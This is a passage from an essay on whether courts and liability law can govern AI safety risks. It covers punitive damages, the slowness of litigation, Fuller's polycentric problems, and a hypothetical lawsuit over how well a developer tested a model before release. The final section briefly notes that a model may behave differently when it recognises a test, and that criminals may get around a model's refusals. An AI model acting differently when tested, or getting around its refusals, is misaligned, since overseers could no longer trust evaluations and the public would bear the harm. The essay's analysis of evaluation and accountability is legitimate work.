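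A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Let *q* be the chance that a developer's conduct causes an uninsurable disaster, *L* the loss from that disaster, and *r* the chance that the same conduct causes a smaller accident for which the developer can pay. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the disaster, a court would add to the damages for the smaller accident:

extra damages = *q* × *L* / *r*

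If *q* is one in 10,000, *L* is $1 trillion and *r* is one in 100, the expected loss is $100 million and the extra damages are $10 billion. The developer would then have a reason to spend up to $100 million to remove the risk, and it would pay the damages before the disaster instead of being sued afterwards, when it would be bankrupt.

The right award is hard to set because no test measures *q*. If the true value were ten times smaller, the right award would be $1 billion. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm, so an award of this size after a modest accident would probably not survive an appeal without new legislation. Still, the present rule charges nothing for the uninsurable part of the risk, which is almost certainly too little. Strict liability alone would be easier to apply, because courts would not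 have to estimate *q*.

### Late, narrow and slow

Courts can sometimes act before harm occurs. In April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended until a hearing in May, after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used it to harass her and would use it to plan more threats (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). Kahn had a specific threat, a specific person making it, and a simple way to reduce it, all of which a judge asked to stop the training of a future model would lack. Liability can influence developers before anyone is hurt, but only if they expect to be caught and to be able to pay.

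Courts also decide each case on its own record. Judge Chhabria's finding about Llama was right for Richard Kadrey's novel but would have been wrong for J.K. Rowling's. Safety litigation is also divided among separate cases. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October filed separately, even though they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. A federal judge has let a suit over a killing and suicide proceed alongside state litigation on the same deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

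Coordinating related suits helps, as with the twelve ChatGPT cases. Judges can also hold a few test trials before the rest, as a California judge arranged for claims that social media harms young people's mental health (Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). When suits are separate, one judge's mistake does less damage if others can hear better evidence and disagree, whereas a single regulator's mistake applies to everyone until somebody corrects it.

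The objection about speed is harder to answer. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month the judge grouped the cases about it, so any verdict will concern a model that ChatGPT's users can no longer choose. A ruling about what developers must do can stay relevant longer than a finding about one model. If a court held that a developer must test its safeguards in long conversations, that duty would also apply to the next chatbot. But the ruling would still come years after OpenAI decided how to test GPT-4o, and other companies would have made many similar decisions in the meantime.

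### Fuller's spider web

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller raised a deeper objection in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He thought the distinguishing feature of a court is that the people affected can present proofs and arguments for a decision in their favour. This works badly for what he called polycentric problems, whose parts depend on each other. He compared them to a spider web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. One of his examples was a will leaving a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. Whether one museum should get a particular picture depends on which others it gets, so a judge cannot sensibly allocate the pictures one by one.

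An order to halt frontier development fits this description well. It would affect customers, employees, investors, safety researchers who need access to strong models, and rivals whom the order does not bind. If five American companies stopped, some of their engineers and customers might move to a developer with weaker safeguards, which the judge could not control. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate suit, reported by CBS News, alleging that four AI companies illegally agreed to slow development. One court could therefore be considering whether to order companies to stop while another considers whether their agreement to slow down was illegal.

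Fuller accepted that nearly every dispute has some polycentric elements, so the question is how many a court can handle. A claim for damages has fewer than a request for an order to run a company differently, because the court decides who pays for a harm and leaves the developer to work out how to avoid the next one. *Raine* and *Mobley* are much closer to damages claims than the nonprofits' suit is.

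Abram Chayes, another law professor, argued in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976) that American judges were already supervising schools and prisons through long-running orders, with help from outside experts. The litigation over Idaho's care budgets is a modest recent example, and also a warning, since the repairs were still unfinished eight years after the ruling. A legislature is better placed than a court to decide whether frontier development should stop. If it does not act, a court can still require a developer to submit to outside testing, which affects fewer people than a halt and is easier to reverse.

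### Did the developer test enough?

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a water utility's control system, and the utility sues the developer for releasing the model without adequate tests. Before the release, the developer had asked the model to carry out a similar attack 500 times in a simulated network, and it had failed every time.

Five hundred failed attempts are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts on average has more than a one in three chance of failing all 500. A criminal who makes 5,000 attempts with that model can expect about ten successes. The developer should have based the number of test attempts on how many a patient attacker might make.

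The utility's expert gives the same model better tools and a day for each attempt instead of an hour, and it succeeds one time in 20. Both results are genuine, as were the results from the short and long prompts from *Beloved*. The court has to decide how much effort a careful developer would have made. A developer that lets customers run the model for a day would have difficulty defending a test that stopped after an hour. But the utility's expert also knows how the real attack worked, which the developer did not, so a fair comparison should use only methods known before the release.

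If the developer tested the finished chatbot, the model may also have refused to help with an attack it was capable of, and the criminal may have found a way around the refusals. Testing a version without refusal training would separate what the model can do from what it refuses to do. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, so the experts should check whether the simulated network looked realistic.

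The experts then have to establish which version of the model they are discussing. The developer may have tested one version in March, released another in May and updated it in July, before an attack in August. The same problem arose in *Pickett* with versions of TrueAllele. Even if the weights stayed the same, a new tool that lets the model run programs could make the March results irrelevant. The developer would need to have preserved the August version, including its instructions and tools.

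Logs could show whether the developer missed warnings from earlier attacks, but a random sample would probably not contain them. If ten suspicious sessions are hidden among two billion, a sample of 20 million has about a one in ten chance of including any of them. Searching for accounts that contacted known targets would work much better. The developer controls those logs and may have deleted many of them before it had reason to expect a lawsuit.

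The developer also holds the records of its tests. As with the failed prompts in *Concord*, the other side would need all of them, including any successful attacks left out of the published report. Without the full list, nobody else could tell whether 500 failed attacks were the complete results or only the most reassuring ones.

To win, the utility would have to prove not only that the testing was poor but also that better testing would have led the developer to delay the model or add a safeguard, and that this would have prevented the attack. The developer might reply that the criminal could have used a freely downloadable model instead. An expert could test that by attempting the same attack with those available in August. Under Weil's strict liability, the utility would not have to prove that the testing was inadequate, but it would still have to prove that the developer's model caused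 the harm.
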